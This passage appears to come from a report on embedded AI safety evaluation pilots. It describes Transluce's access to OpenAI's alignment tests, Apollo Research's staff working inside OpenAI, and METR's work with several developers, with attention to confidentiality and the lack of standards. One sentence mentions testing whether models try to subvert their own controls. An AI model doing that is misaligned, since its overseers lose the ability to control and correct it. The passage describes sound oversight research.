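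Transluce's part of the pilot is the most relevant to evaluation details, because its job is to examine OpenAI's internal alignment tests. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for six weeks from early December its staff may review selected evaluations and a large number of transcripts, and run some of their own tests on a handful of models. Transcripts are often enough to reveal a length limit or an error in how answers were read. But OpenAI decides which evaluations they see and whether to grant requests for more, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will report which requests OpenAI refused. TMTPost's *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估*, a Chinese news brief, reports that the assessors can also consult source code and training data, but Transluce's own terms, which are better evidence, mention neither.

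Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine, among other things, whether evaluations can bring out a model's attempts to subvert its own controls. Answering this question about elicitation should involve looking closely at prompts and scaffolds.

These arrangements could uncover faults in one company's tests, but they are meant to assess risk, not to check whether scores from different companies are comparable. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. METR is working with both developers, so it could in principle notice if they ran the same test with different scaffolds or graders, but confidentiality might prevent it from publishing the comparison.
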